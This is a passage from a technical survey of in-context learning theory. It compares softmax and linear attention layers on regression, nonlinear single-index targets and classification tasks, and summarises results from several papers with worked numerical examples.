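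Takanami and colleagues also split each prediction into a signal and two kinds of random error, one of which they call memorisation noise. This noise is small when the estimate from the prompt points in directions where the pool's tasks vary strongly. Longer prompts increase it for new tasks from the subspace, although they reduce the other errors. As in the model of Lu and colleagues, this form of memorisation involves only the pool's covariance.

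Finite pretraining prompts are useful here. If the layer trained on infinitely long prompts, the data would not constrain the weights in directions outside the subspace, and those weights would keep their random starting values. In simulations, such layers did worse than layers trained on finite prompts. The random variation in a finite prompt extends to every direction and acts like a ridge penalty on the weights, with a strength of order d/N.

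The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics in which one step lacks rigorous justification, but its results closely match simulations with d between 40 and 60. Takanami and colleagues also trained a one-layer softmax model on the same tasks. They found that its errors on familiar tasks and on new tasks from the subspace fell as r decreased, as in the linear theory, but they saw no sharp transition at r = k.

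## What the softmax changes

Language models use softmax attention, whereas nearly all the results so far are for layers without it. If a token's value depends only on its label and its score only on its input, as in the best linear layer, a softmax layer with one head predicts

ŷ = v · Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢᵀA x_query) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀA x_query).

As before, v is the value weight and A is the upper-left d × d block of the merged key-query matrix. Both sums run over only the labelled examples, because most analyses exclude the query token.

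### A weighted average of the labels

Apart from the factor v, the prediction is a weighted average of the labels, with larger weights for examples that score higher with the query. Statisticians call such a predictor a kernel smoother. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) relates it to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a kernel smoother from 1964 whose weights decrease as an input's distance from the query increases. The match is exact if all inputs have length one and A = aI, because then xᵢ·x_query = 1 − ‖xᵢ − x_query‖²/2 and the weights are proportional to exp(−a‖xᵢ − x_query‖²/2). If the inputs differ in length, as Gaussian inputs do, the largest weight goes to the input that lies farthest in the direction of A x_query, which may not be the input nearest to the query.

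With v = 1, a softmax layer predicts a weighted average of the example labels, so its prediction can't lie outside their range. In the earlier prompt, the examples were (1, 3) and (2, 6), the query was 4, and the linear layer with v = 1 and A = 0.4 correctly predicted 12. With the same weights, a softmax layer gives the two labels weights of 0.17 and 0.83 and predicts 5.5. No choice of A can raise this above 6. Setting v = 2 raises the limit to 12, but predicting 24 for the query 8 would require v = 4. The linear layer has no such limit, since doubling the query doubles its scores and its prediction.

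### When softmax and linear attention agree

The limit on the range matters less in long prompts, which contain more extreme labels. For Gaussian inputs and an infinitely long prompt, the limit disappears and the two kinds of layer compute the same function.

Let the inputs have mean zero and covariance Λ, and write a = A x_query. The sums in the prediction become expectations, in which the Gaussian density of x is multiplied by exp(a·x). Completing the square in the exponent gives

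a·x − ½ xᵀΛ⁻¹x = −½ (x − Λa)ᵀΛ⁻¹(x − Λa) + ½ aᵀΛa.

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. What remains is the original Gaussian shifted to the mean Λa. The weighted average of the inputs is therefore ΛA x_query. Since each label is w·xᵢ plus noise that averages out, the prediction is

ŷ = v wᵀΛA x_query.

A linear layer predicts v gᵀA x_query. With infinitely many examples, g equals Λw, so the linear layer makes the same prediction as the softmax layer. Both layers answer every query correctly if vA = Λ⁻¹.

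The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero. If their mean is m instead, the softmax-weighted average is m + ΛA x_query, whereas linear attention produces (Λ + mmᵀ)A x_query. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the softmax output is generally nonlinear in the query. For example, let d = 1 and w = 1, and let the inputs be uniform between −1 and 1. Their variance is then 1/3, so a linear layer needs vA = 3. A softmax layer with v = 1 and A = 3 predicts 0.67 for the query 1 and 0.44 for the query 0.5. With v = 10 and A = 0.3, it predicts 0.99 for the query 1, because the exponential is nearly linear for small scores.

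Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study how quickly a finite prompt approaches this limit. They treat the prompt as a probability distribution over tokens, which lets them describe finite and infinite prompts with the same formula. They bound the expected squared difference between the outputs for M tokens and for infinitely many by

c₁ σ⁶ ln(M) / M^(c₂/σ²),

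where σ ≥ 1 measures the spread of the tokens, labels included, and c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the layer's weights. Similar bounds hold for the gradients. The distribution need not be Gaussian, although the infinite-prompt output is then usually not linear. The exponent can be small, which makes the guaranteed rate very slow. If c₂/σ² were 0.1, for instance, a tenfold reduction of the bound would take about 10¹⁰ times as many examples.

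These bounds let Boursier and Boyer transfer the convergence proof for linear attention to softmax attention. They assume noiseless labels and starting weights with the same block structure as in Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. They prove that for every ε > 0 there is a prompt length N(ε) beyond which gradient flow on the softmax layer ends with a loss below ε. The proof follows the infinite-prompt flow until its loss is nearly zero. If N is large enough, the finite-prompt flow stays close to it until then and also reaches a low loss, which stays low because gradient flow never raises the loss. The theorem does not give a formula for N(ε) or show that the weights converge at a fixed N.

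A rough estimate of the length is possible with a result from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*. They measure how concentrated the attention weights pᵢ are by the sum of their squares, which is 1/N if all N weights are equal and 1 if one example has all the weight. For inputs with identity covariance, they show that

Σᵢ pᵢ² ≈ exp(‖A x_query‖²) / N,

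as long as ‖A x_query‖ is well below √(2 log N). Effectively, the layer averages only N·exp(−‖A x_query‖²) labels. For larger values of ‖A x_query‖, the weight piles up on a few examples and the output stops growing in proportion to the query.

The infinite-prompt solution for identity covariance is A = d^(−1/4) I and v = d^(1/4). With d = 20 and a query of typical length, ‖A x_query‖² is √20, or about 4.5, so the layer effectively averages N/87 labels. By this approximation, a layer with these weights needs roughly 40,000 examples to reduce the error to 1% of the variance of the correct answer, compared with about 2,100 for the linear layer. Training on finite prompts can find better weights, so a trained layer should need fewer than 40,000.

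In Boursier and Boyer's experiments, with d = 5 and ordinary random starting weights, the softmax layer had a higher loss than the linear one at every prompt length. The gap shrank as prompts got longer, and both losses approached the noise level. The weights of the two layers also followed increasingly similar paths during training. Correlated inputs slowed the approach to the limit. But the softmax layer trained more reliably than the linear one, which failed to train from some random starts.

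### One head or two

For a linear layer, only the product vA matters. For a softmax layer on finite prompts, the individual sizes of v and A also matter. Let the inputs have identity covariance, let w·x have variance 1, and let the label noise have variance σ². With A = aI, the approximation of Chen and colleagues for the error beyond the noise is

(1 − va)² + (1 + σ²) v² exp(da²) / N.

The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second is the random scatter of a weighted average of noisy labels. If c = va is held constant, the second term is proportional to exp(da²)/a². This grows when a is large, because few examples then have most of the weight. It also grows when a is small, because v must then be large and amplifies the scatter. The minimum is at a = 1/√d, where the scatter term equals

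e · (1 + σ²) d c² / N, with e ≈ 2.72.

The corresponding term for a linear layer is the same without the factor e, apart from a small correction. One softmax head therefore needs almost three times as many examples as a linear layer to reach the same error. With d = 20, 400 examples and noise as large as the signal, the best single head's error is about 21% of the signal variance, and the linear layer's is 9%.

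A second head removes this disadvantage. Let one head use the matrix γI and the value weight v, and let the other use −γI and −v. If γ is small, exp(±γs) ≈ 1 ± γs, and each head's weighted average is approximately

ȳ ± γ · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_query,

where ȳ and x̄ are the averages of the labels and the inputs. Subtracting the two averages cancels ȳ, which contains no information about the query, and leaves

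ŷ ≈ 2vγ · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_query.

This is a gradient step of size 2vγ in which the prompt's mean input is subtracted from every example's input. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) call it debiased gradient descent in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. When the inputs have mean zero and the prompt is much longer than d, it is almost the same as the ordinary step. The difference of two averages, scaled by v, can lie far outside the range of the labels because v can be as large as necessary.

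The earlier two-dimensional prompt had labels 2, −1 and 1, scores 1, 2 and 3, and a correct answer of 0. With γ = 0.1, the positive head's average is 0.636 and the negative head's is 0.703, both close to the mean label of 0.667. Multiplying their difference by v = 5 gives −0.333, which matches the debiased step of size 1, whereas the ordinary step of size 1 predicted 1. The two steps differ so much because the three inputs have a large mean, which is very unusual for a sample from a mean-zero distribution.

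Training reaches this arrangement from ordinary random initializations. He et al. trained softmax layers with one to four heads on prompts with d = 5, 40 examples and noise variance 0.1. In every head, A became a multiple of the identity and the value came to depend only on the label. The single head ended with a = 0.52 and v = 1.42, roughly matching the 0.45 and 1.63 given by the formulas above. In the two-head layer, one head ended with a = 0.13 and v = 3.50, and the other with a = −0.13 and v = −3.50. In a four-head layer, one head was positive, two negative heads acted together as one, and the fourth shrank to zero. All layers with two or more heads made nearly identical predictions, with lower errors than the single-head layer.

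For a pair of opposite heads, the factor e·d in the scatter term becomes sinh(dγ²)/γ², which falls towards d as γ goes to zero. At the learned value of 0.13 it is already within about 0.1% of d, so training has little left to gain by shrinking γ further. In this limit, He and colleagues find the best step size to be

1 / (1 + (1 + σ²) d/N).

This is almost exactly the shrinkage of the best linear layer. For their settings it equals 0.88, and the trained two-head layer had a step size of 0.89.

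The exponential function isn't essential to this result. He et al. replaced exp(s) with 1 + Cs, (1 + Cs)² or 1 + tanh(s), still dividing by the sum, for several values of C. The two heads again took opposite signs, and the effective step size was between 0.88 and 1.01 each time. These functions are all normalised and nearly linear around zero.

Normalisation also explains an apparent conflict over which layer is better. He et al. trained their layers on 40 examples and tested them on 10 to 100. The softmax layers kept improving on longer prompts, while the linear layer's error rose beyond 40 examples. But their linear layer always divided its sum by 40, so doubling the length of the test prompt roughly doubled its output. The linear layers in most of the theory divide by the actual number of examples and do improve with longer prompts. Boursier and Boyer also divided by the actual number,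 and they trained and tested at the same length. The softmax advantage that He et al. found on long prompts therefore comes from dividing by the right number, which a linear layer can also do.

When He and colleagues gave the inputs correlations of 0.5^|i−j|, the two heads again had opposite signs, but A was no longer a multiple of the identity. It depended on the input covariance, as the preconditioner does in linear attention.

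### Training on a fixed set of inputs

The results on long prompts compare softmax training with linear training. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, instead follow the softmax weights directly, on much simpler data. Every input, including the query, is one of J fixed orthonormal vectors. The labels have no noise, and each prompt has many more than J examples. Gradient descent starts from A = 0, with v fixed at 1.

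Under these assumptions, the query almost always appears among the examples together with its correct label. The layer retrieves this label by putting all its weight on the examples identical to the query. Suppose J = 100, all vectors are equally common, and the query scores a with itself and 0 with the others. The correct label's total weight is then e^a/(e^a + 99), which is 1% at a = 0, 50% at a = log 100 ≈ 4.6, and 99% at twice that score.

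When all J vectors are about equally common, training has two phases. In the first, each vector's score with itself grows until the correct label has a substantial share of the attention weight. This takes on the order of (J² log J)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. In the second phase, the remaining error goes to zero.

If one vector makes up a constant fraction of all inputs and the others are rare, queries with the common vector skip the first phase, because its label has a large share of the weight from the start. Queries with a rare vector go through four phases:

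1. The common vector's label dominates the average and is wrong for this query, so training first lowers the score between the two vectors, to about −½ log J. This cuts the common vector's share of the weight to the order of 1/√J.
2. Lowering that score further now gains little, and the rare vector's score with itself starts to grow, reaching about ½ log J.
3. That score grows faster and faster until it reaches log J, where the correct label has a constant share of the weight.
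4. The error converges to nearly zero.

For large J and a fixed target error, the first two phases take up most of the training time. By the end, the layer predicts as accurately for rare inputs as for the common one.

The trained layer also works on task vectors that weren't in its training data, since its attention weights don't depend on the labels. It also avoids an error that linear attention makes on these data. When P is the inverse of the inputs' second-moment matrix, a linear layer predicts the correct label times the ratio of the query vector's actual count in the prompt to its expected count. If the vector appears 12 times where 10 were expected, the linear prediction is 20% too large. The softmax corrects for this by dividing by the actual total weight.

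This is still a lookup, however, so we can infer little from it about regression on inputs that never repeat. Chen and colleagues prove that such concentrated attention is suboptimal when Gaussian inputs come with noisy labels, because putting all the weight on one example copies its noise into the prediction instead of averaging the noise across examples.

### Training several heads on Gaussian inputs

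Chen and colleagues analyse gradient flow for several softmax heads with separate key and query matrices. The inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, and d and N are both large with a fixed ratio. The labels are vectors and can be noisy. After a rotation, each entry of a label is a separate linear problem that depends on its own block of the inputs. The model has at least as many heads as there are problems.

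Their starting weights are very special. All heads begin with the same small positive key-query weights, and for each problem one head has a slightly larger value weight than the rest. Training then has three phases:

1. During the warm-up, the loss falls slowly. The head with the larger value weight for a problem also gains key-query weight faster, which in turn speeds up the growth of its value weight, so its lead widens.
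2. During the emergence phase, this head's weights for the problem grow rapidly, and the loss for that problem drops suddenly.
3. In the convergence phase, the weights settle at a limit in which one head handles each problem. The other heads' value weights for it are negligible.

The length of the warm-up is inversely proportional to the initial size of the key-query weights, much as in linear attention with separate key and query matrices.

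In the limit, each head is the best single head for its own problem. If that problem involves d₁ inputs, the head has A = I/√d₁ on its block and zero elsewhere. Chen and colleagues find that for long prompts, using one head for all the problems gives a larger error than using one head per problem, by a factor equal to the number of problems. For three equal problems with 30 inputs in total, 300 examples and noise as large as the signal, their formulas give an error of about 35% with one head and 15% with three.

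The starting weights affect the result more here than they seemed to in linear attention. The convergence theorem assumes that all the key-query and value weights start positive. The equations of motion keep them positive, so the heads can never form a pair with opposite signs. With several heads and a single problem, training therefore ends at the one-head solution, which keeps the extra factor e in the scatter. The theorem is correct for these starting weights, but He and colleagues' layers reached the better two-head solution from ordinary random starts.

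He and colleagues explain the emergence of opposite pairs with an approximate loss that extends the one-head formula to several heads. In the first stage of training, each head's value and key-query weights push one another towards the same sign. Meanwhile, the sum of all value weights goes to zero, because any remaining sum adds a multiple of the mean label to the prediction, which contributes only noise. In the second stage, the key-query weights of the active heads become equal in size. They then slowly shrink while the value weights grow, and the step size stays nearly constant. The approximation is accurate for small weights and long prompts, but He and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent on the exact loss converges to this solution.

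They also trained layers on several problems at once. When there were more heads than problems, different heads specialised in different problems. When there were fewer, down to about one head for every two problems, a single head contributed to solving several of them.

*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* obtains an explicit convergence rate from the same Gaussian shift, but for a different learning problem. All the training data come from one fixed linear map, so the weights can store that map and the layer doesn't have to learn it from the prompt. With infinitely many tokens, the loss becomes the squared distance between a product of two matrices and a fixed target. This suggested a new training algorithm called Hera, which rescales the weights according to the covariance of the tokens. Rescaling amounts to multiplying the training gradient by a preconditioner. (This preconditioner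 acts on weight updates, whereas P acts inside the prompt.)

For a variant, Hera-PSD, the paper proves that the excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor that is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers any number of layers trained together and assumes small random starting weights and a symmetric positive definite target matrix. In an experiment on predicting a nonlinear time series, the original Hera had a 98.1% lower test error than the standard optimiser AdamW after the same number of steps. The proven rate makes it plausible that a similar one could replace Boursier and Boyer's unspecified N(ε). However, the proof depends on all tokens coming from one distribution, whereas in-context learning draws a new task for every prompt.

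### Adapting to the smoothness of the target

A weighted average can approximate nonlinear functions. Its accuracy depends on how large A is, because A determines the size of the neighbourhood around the query in which the layer averages labels. Collins and colleagues call this neighbourhood the attention window. A wide window reduces noise by averaging over many labels, but it includes labels from places where the function has a different value. A narrow window avoids this error but averages out less of the noise.

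They fix v at 1 and describe how quickly a function can change by its Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

For inputs on a sphere and two families of functions built from linear ones, the paper proves that the best window after pretraining narrows as L grows and widens as the noise grows. If every pretraining function is constant, the best choice is A = 0, which weights all labels equally. If the functions change so fast that only the nearest example is informative, the best layer puts all its weight on that example.

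A linear layer has no adjustable window, because multiplying A by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves the examples' relative influence unchanged. Collins and colleagues prove that the lowest loss a linear layer can reach on their tasks is higher than the loss of the pretrained softmax layer. On the earlier family f(x) = ±‖x‖², the best linear layer always outputs 0, while a softmax head with A = 0 and v = 1 outputs the mean label, which is close to d or −d in a long prompt. The softmax head's error is then 2/(d + 2) of the error of always answering 0, or about 9% for d = 20.

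Pretraining sets the window, which then stays the same for every prompt. Collins and colleagues show that the layer can learn new tasks whose Lipschitz constant is about the same as that of the pretraining tasks, and that changing only this constant makes the layer less accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure for a single head pretrained on linear tasks. When the labels come from a polynomial, the head multiplies terms of degree r by roughly d^((1−r)/2). For d = 20, it leaves linear terms unchanged, shrinks quadratic terms to 22% of their size and multiplies constants by 4.5.

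A can also be large in some directions and zero in others. For linear tasks whose task vectors lie in a common subspace, Collins and colleagues prove that the best A projects the inputs onto that subspace. The layer then ignores differences between inputs that do not affect the label. Linear attention did the same when its pretraining tasks shared a subspace. These theorems describe the best weights but do not show that training reaches them.

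### Which linear-attention results carry over

Softmax attention can still implement the preconditioned gradient step in two situations, which require different assumptions. In the first, the prompt is very long and the inputs are mean-zero Gaussian, and a single head is enough. The second uses a pair of heads with opposite signs and small key-query weights. It doesn't require Gaussian inputs or an extremely long prompt, because it relies only on the exponential being nearly linear around zero. The second is probably more relevant in practice, because real transformers have several heads per layer and the layers trained by He and colleagues learned such a pair without special initialization.

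Softmax attention also keeps the shrinkage tuned to the pretraining length, even though it normalises the attention weights. A two-head layer trained on 40 examples with d = 5 keeps its step size of about 0.88 at test, so its error still levels off at about 1.5% of the signal variance with unlimited examples.

The convergence guarantee carries over to softmax attention only for structured starting weights and prompts of unspecified length. At a fixed ratio of d to N, the available proof shows convergence to the weaker one-head solution, so the evidence that ordinary training finds the gradient step at realistic prompt lengths comes from experiments.

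The claim that one layer can do no better than a linear fit does not apply to softmax attention, because a softmax layer can also average the labels of nearby inputs. This helps little when labels are linear in the inputs, and the best softmax layers then behave almost linearly. For some other targets, the layer learns nothing without this averaging.

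## Classification and nonlinear targets

Mahankali and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of nonlinear labels, the best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares problem. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the target. A useful test case is the single-index model, where the labels are y = f(z) with z = w·x. Here f is the same for all prompts, but the task vector w changes. Let the inputs have independent standard Gaussian entries and let w have length one, so that z is standard normal.

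### Linear attention learns only the linear component

Any such f splits into a multiple of z and a remainder:

f(z) = a₁z + remainder, with a₁ = E[z f(z)].

The remainder is uncorrelated with every entry of x. The layer's only information about w is g, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, which approaches a₁w in a long prompt. The best layer's output is also linear in the query, so at best it can predict a₁z.

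In October 2026, *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* extended this argument to finite data. When d is large and a₁ is not zero, the layer has the same error as on a linear problem with task vectors a₁w and extra label noise. The extra noise has the same variance as the remainder. Lu and colleagues' formulas then apply unchanged. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but the result agrees with simulations for f(z) = sin z and f(z) = tanh z.

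For the target y = z + (z² − 1), the term z² − 1 has mean zero, variance 2 and no correlation with z, so a₁ = 1 and the labels have variance 3. With unlimited examples, the layer predicts z. It predicts 2 at z = 2, where the label is 5, and −2 at z = −2, where the label is 1. Its expected squared error is 2, and more prompts, tasks or examples can't lower it. In short prompts, the quadratic term also raises the error by making g noisier. With N = 2d, the best layer multiplies g by 0.4 and has an error of 2.6. If the labels were just z, it would multiply g by 0.67.

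Removing the first term leaves y = z² − 1, for which a₁ is zero and g contains only random scatter. The best layer outputs zero and has an error of 2. A layer fitted to a finite number n of prompts without a weight penalty does worse, because it fits the scatter. Its error is 4 at n = 2d², regardless of the context length and the number of tasks.

The limit is much milder for functions that are nearly linear over the usual range of z. For f(z) = sin z, the linear component accounts for 85% of the variance.

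### A nonlinear readout after attention

The simplest remedy is to apply a nonlinear function to the attention layer's output. If the layer outputs z, the correct label is z + (z² − 1). Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare this approach with applying a fixed nonlinear feature map to each input before linear attention. They draw inputs and task vectors uniformly from a sphere, which for large d is nearly the same as the Gaussian setting above.

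The readout model is trained in two stages. The first stage fits the attention matrix, with a fixed function in place of the readout. The second stage freezes the attention matrix and fits the readout, a function of a single number, on new prompts. In the fixed-feature model, only the attention matrix is trained.

Their theorem covers very large d, noiseless labels, and unlimited pretraining prompts and tasks. For y = z + (z² − 1), with equally long prompts in pretraining and at test, it gives these errors:

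| Context length | Linear attention | With a readout after it | With linear and quadratic features before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 2.60 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| 20d | 2.13 | 0.62 | 2.13 |
| 2d² | 2.00 | 0 | 0.55 |

The fixed-feature model must estimate a separate coefficient for each of about d²/2 quadratic features, which takes on the order of d² examples. The readout model estimates only the direction w and gets the quadratic term from the same estimate. It also needs on the order of d² training prompts, whereas the fixed-feature model needs on the order of d⁴.

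The readout has two weaknesses. It depends on the target's linear term, because when there is none, as in y = z² − 1, the attention layer gives it only scatter. It is also tuned to the amount of scatter at the prompt length used in pretraining, so a longer test prompt can raise the error, whereas in the fixed-feature model longer prompts always help.

Gu and colleagues also trained both models with d = 32, 1,024 examples per prompt, labels with variance 1 and a pool of only 24 tasks. After 1.2 million prompts, the fixed-feature model had a lower error than the readout model on tasks from the pool (0.037 against 0.046) but a higher error on new tasks (0.657 against 0.354). Neither model does well on new tasks when trained on fewer tasks than there are dimensions.

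*How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) places a full MLP after linear attention and trains the model in two stages. It takes a single gradient step on the attention weights and the MLP's first layer, then fits the MLP's second layer by ridge regression. Two-stage training like this is a common way to keep the mathematics tractable.

### Learned features before attention

If an MLP comes before attention, it can learn which features the tasks need. The combined model predicts

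ŷ = φ(x_query)ᵀ P · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ),

where φ(x) is the vector of features that the MLP computes. This is the gradient step from before with φ(x) in place of x. In a deep network, the MLP of one layer could play this part for the attention of the next.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, assume that all tasks share a set of unknown features and that each prompt draws new coefficients for them. The features might be sin x₁ and x₁x₂, with labels 2 sin x₁ − x₁x₂ in one prompt and −sin x₁ + 3x₁x₂ in another. No feature can be a linear combination of the others, but the features need not be orthogonal and the inputs need not be Gaussian. They idealise the model instead, with an infinitely wide MLP, infinitely long prompts, and an attention matrix that is always optimal for the current MLP, which leaves only the MLP to be trained.

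The resulting loss provably has no bad local minima. At any point that isn't a global minimum, some direction lowers the loss, either because the slope is nonzero or because the loss curves downward, as it does at the saddle v = a = 0 in the earlier one-dimensional example. At a global minimum, the MLP has learned the shared features up to an invertible linear transformation, and the model correctly predicts any new combination of them. For a target outside their span, it finds the best linear combination of the features. The proof that training avoids the saddles is not fully rigorous, and the convergence rates apply to a modified version of training that occasionally replaces some neurons.

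*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for finite data. The inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, and the labels are single-index polynomials plus bounded noise. All task vectors lie in an unknown subspace of dimension r, with r at most of order √d. The polynomial may differ between tasks, but its Hermite expansion has no constant or linear term, so z² − 1 is allowed and linear attention alone would learn nothing.

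Training has two stages:

1. The MLP's input weights take one gradient step while the attention matrix stays at small random values. This step turns the weights towards the subspace that contains the task vectors.
2. The MLP's offsets are redrawn at random and the MLP is frozen. The attention matrix is then fitted to new prompts with a penalty on large weights, which is a convex problem.

An example with r = 2 shows what attention does after that. If w = (0.6, 0.8) in the subspace, then

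z² − 1 = 0.36(x₁² − 1) + 0.64(x₂² − 1) + 0.96x₁x₂.

As the prompt grows, the average of y·x₁x₂ tends to 0.96, the coefficient of x₁x₂. The average of y(x₁² − 1) tends to 0.72, which is twice the coefficient of x₁² − 1 because that feature has variance 2. The attention matrix corrects for this factor. A new w changes the coefficients but not the features.

Let p be the highest degree of the polynomials and q the lowest. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem requires on the order of r^(4p) examples in the test prompt, regardless of d. Pretraining does depend on d, and its first stage needs about d^(q+1) r^q tasks. By contrast, any method that uses only the prompt needs at least on the order of d examples, because w has d unknown entries.

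The bound is far too loose to use as an estimate. For quadratic labels it grows as r⁸, so with d = 1,000 it is below d only for r ≤ 2, ignoring constants. Oko and colleagues' experiments with a 12-layer GPT-2 model give more direct evidence that the number of examples needed does not depend on d. With r = 8, the error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 nearly coincided, while raising r from 2 to 8 at fixed d increased the number of examples needed.

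*In-Context Learning with Representations* (2024) proves that gradient descent on a single softmax attention layer with several heads lowers the training loss exponentially fast on nonlinear regression tasks, even when each prompt contains only a few examples.

### Classification with well-separated clusters

*Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) studies classification with two clusters of inputs, centred at μ and −μ. Each point's label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its input is yμ plus Gaussian noise. The direction of μ is random in each prompt. The linear attention layer computes the usual x_queryᵀPg, and the sign of this output is the predicted class.

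Frei and Vardi train only P, on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yŷ)). If some P classifies every pretraining query correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so gradient descent never reaches a minimum. P grows without bound, but its direction converges to that of the max-margin solution, the smallest P with yŷ ≥ 1 on every pretraining prompt. Their theorems describe this solution.

The pretraining clusters must be very far apart. With noise of variance 1 in every direction, the length of μ must be well above √d, so for d = 100 the centres are more than 20 standard deviations apart. Pretraining then succeeds with one labelled example per prompt and a number of prompts proportional to d. At test time, the clusters can be much closer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a length of μ that stays constant as d grows is enough if the prompt is long, and a length of order d^(1/4) is enough if the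 prompt has a single example.

The trained layer also tolerates wrong labels in the test prompt, although the pretraining data had none. If 20 of 100 labels are flipped, g is about 0.6μ instead of μ, plus noise, and the predicted classes stay the same.

More surprisingly, the layer can reproduce the wrong labels in its prompt and still classify new points well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. For example, if a prompt paired countries with capitals and listed a wrong capital for one country, the layer would repeat the error when asked about that country but still give the correct capitals for countries not in the prompt.

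An example with d = 10,000 and a centre of length 20 shows how this happens. Suppose P is a multiple of the identity, which the trained matrix resembles, and two of 11 examples have flipped labels. If the query is one of these two inputs, its score with itself is its squared length, about 10,400, which counts towards the wrong label. The other ten examples contribute a net score of about 8 × 400 = 3,200 towards the right one, so the model predicts the wrong label. A new query has no copy of itself in the prompt, so the 11 examples contribute a net 7 × 400 = 2,800 towards the right label, with a random error of less than 400. The effect requires many more dimensions than examples, and clusters that are neither too close nor too far apart.

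### Predicting probabilities

When classes overlap, a good classifier should also quantify its uncertainty. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts in which a label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βz)) and 0 otherwise. Here z = w·x is again standard normal, and β controls how sharply the classes separate. A softmax converts the linear attention layer's final output into class probabilities, but it is not applied to the attention weights. The layer's ideal output, called the logit, is βz.

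For large d, they find that the trained layer's logit has the form

s·z + (noise from the prompt) + (noise from pretraining).

The number s determines calibration, meaning whether the probabilities have the right size. The prompt noise shrinks as the test prompt gets longer. The pretraining noise arises because training on a finite number of prompts leaves P slightly different from a multiple of the identity, and it shrinks as n/d² grows. With unlimited test-prompt examples, unlimited pretraining prompts and no weight penalty, the layer outputs exactly βz.

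Binary labels carry little information about w. By their formulas, for β = 1 and unlimited pretraining prompts, the prompt noise at M = 4d in a layer with the correct scale s = 1 would have a standard deviation of 1.7, larger than that of the true logit. Pretraining at this length therefore shrinks s to roughly 0.22. The scale stays fixed at test, as in regression, so even with unlimited examples, the layer outputs a probability of about 61% for a query with z = 2, when the true probability is 88%. The predicted class is still correct.

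Without a weight penalty, a finite solution exists only if n/d² exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2 if the labels are random, and it rises with β and with the pretraining length. Below the threshold, some P classifies all pretraining queries correctly, and the weights grow without limit. Frei and Vardi work in this regime, where the predicted class can be reliable but the probabilities drift towards 0 and 1. Simulations and fully trained linear layers closely match the formulas of Rysmakhanov and colleagues, while standard softmax attention behaves similarly only qualitatively.

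### Softmax attention as a classifier

A linear layer scores a class by the dot product of the query with the sum of that class's examples. This fails when one class covers a wide region and its neighbour a narrow one. In two dimensions, let class A have examples at angles of 0°, 40° and 80° on the unit circle, and class B at 100°, 105° and 110°. A query at 78° is only 2° from an example of A, but its average dot product with the examples is 0.67 for A and 0.89 for B, so the linear layer chooses B. A softmax head with weights proportional to exp(50 xᵢ·x_query) puts 97% of its weight on A.

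*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies tasks of this type. Each class has a random prototype vector on a sphere, and each input of length one belongs to the class of its nearest prototype. The paper shows that linear and softmax attention layers can both take one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for class probabilities. Starting from zero weights, which give every class the same probability, one step produces exactly the linear layer's scores. Softmax attention is a kernel smoother, and it takes the step on nonlinear features that correspond to a Gaussian kernel. Its step size also adapts to the prompt, because the softmax divides by the examples' total kernel weight, which makes the step smaller when many examples lie near the query.

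Trained layers of both kinds closely matched these hand-built steps. Softmax attention did better on the harder tasks, but only with both the right kernel width and the adaptive step size.

Proofs about training softmax classifiers make stronger assumptions about the data. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (2024), every input is the sum of one relevant pattern and a smaller multiple of one irrelevant pattern, and all patterns are orthogonal and equally long. Each task is defined by labeling one relevant pattern +1 and another −1, so ten relevant patterns give 90 tasks.

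Li and colleagues study a model with one softmax attention head followed by an MLP. Stochastic gradient descent trains all the weights except the MLP's output weights, which stay at random values of equal magnitude. After training, attention concentrates on the examples that share the query's relevant pattern, and the MLP outputs their label. The paper proves that training on a small share of the tasks is enough for the model to generalize to the rest, and that it also generalizes to patterns that are certain linear combinations of those seen in training. The model needs less training data when more of the examples share the query's pattern. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights, a constant fraction of the MLP, barely affects accuracy, but removing neurons with large weights causes an error at least proportional to the fraction removed.

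As in Huang and colleagues' analysis, the orthogonal patterns reduce the task to looking up a matching example. The proof doesn't cover inputs whose relevant patterns overlap.

### Locating a decision threshold

A decision stump classifies an input by comparing one of its entries with a threshold. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, ask how a softmax head learns to find the threshold θ. Their inputs are single numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with label 1 if x ≤ θ and 0 otherwise. The relevant entry and the direction of the inequality are therefore known in advance. The head outputs the average of the inputs xᵢ with weights proportional to

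exp(λyᵢ + μxᵢ),

and pretraining adjusts only λ and μ, using the true thresholds as targets.

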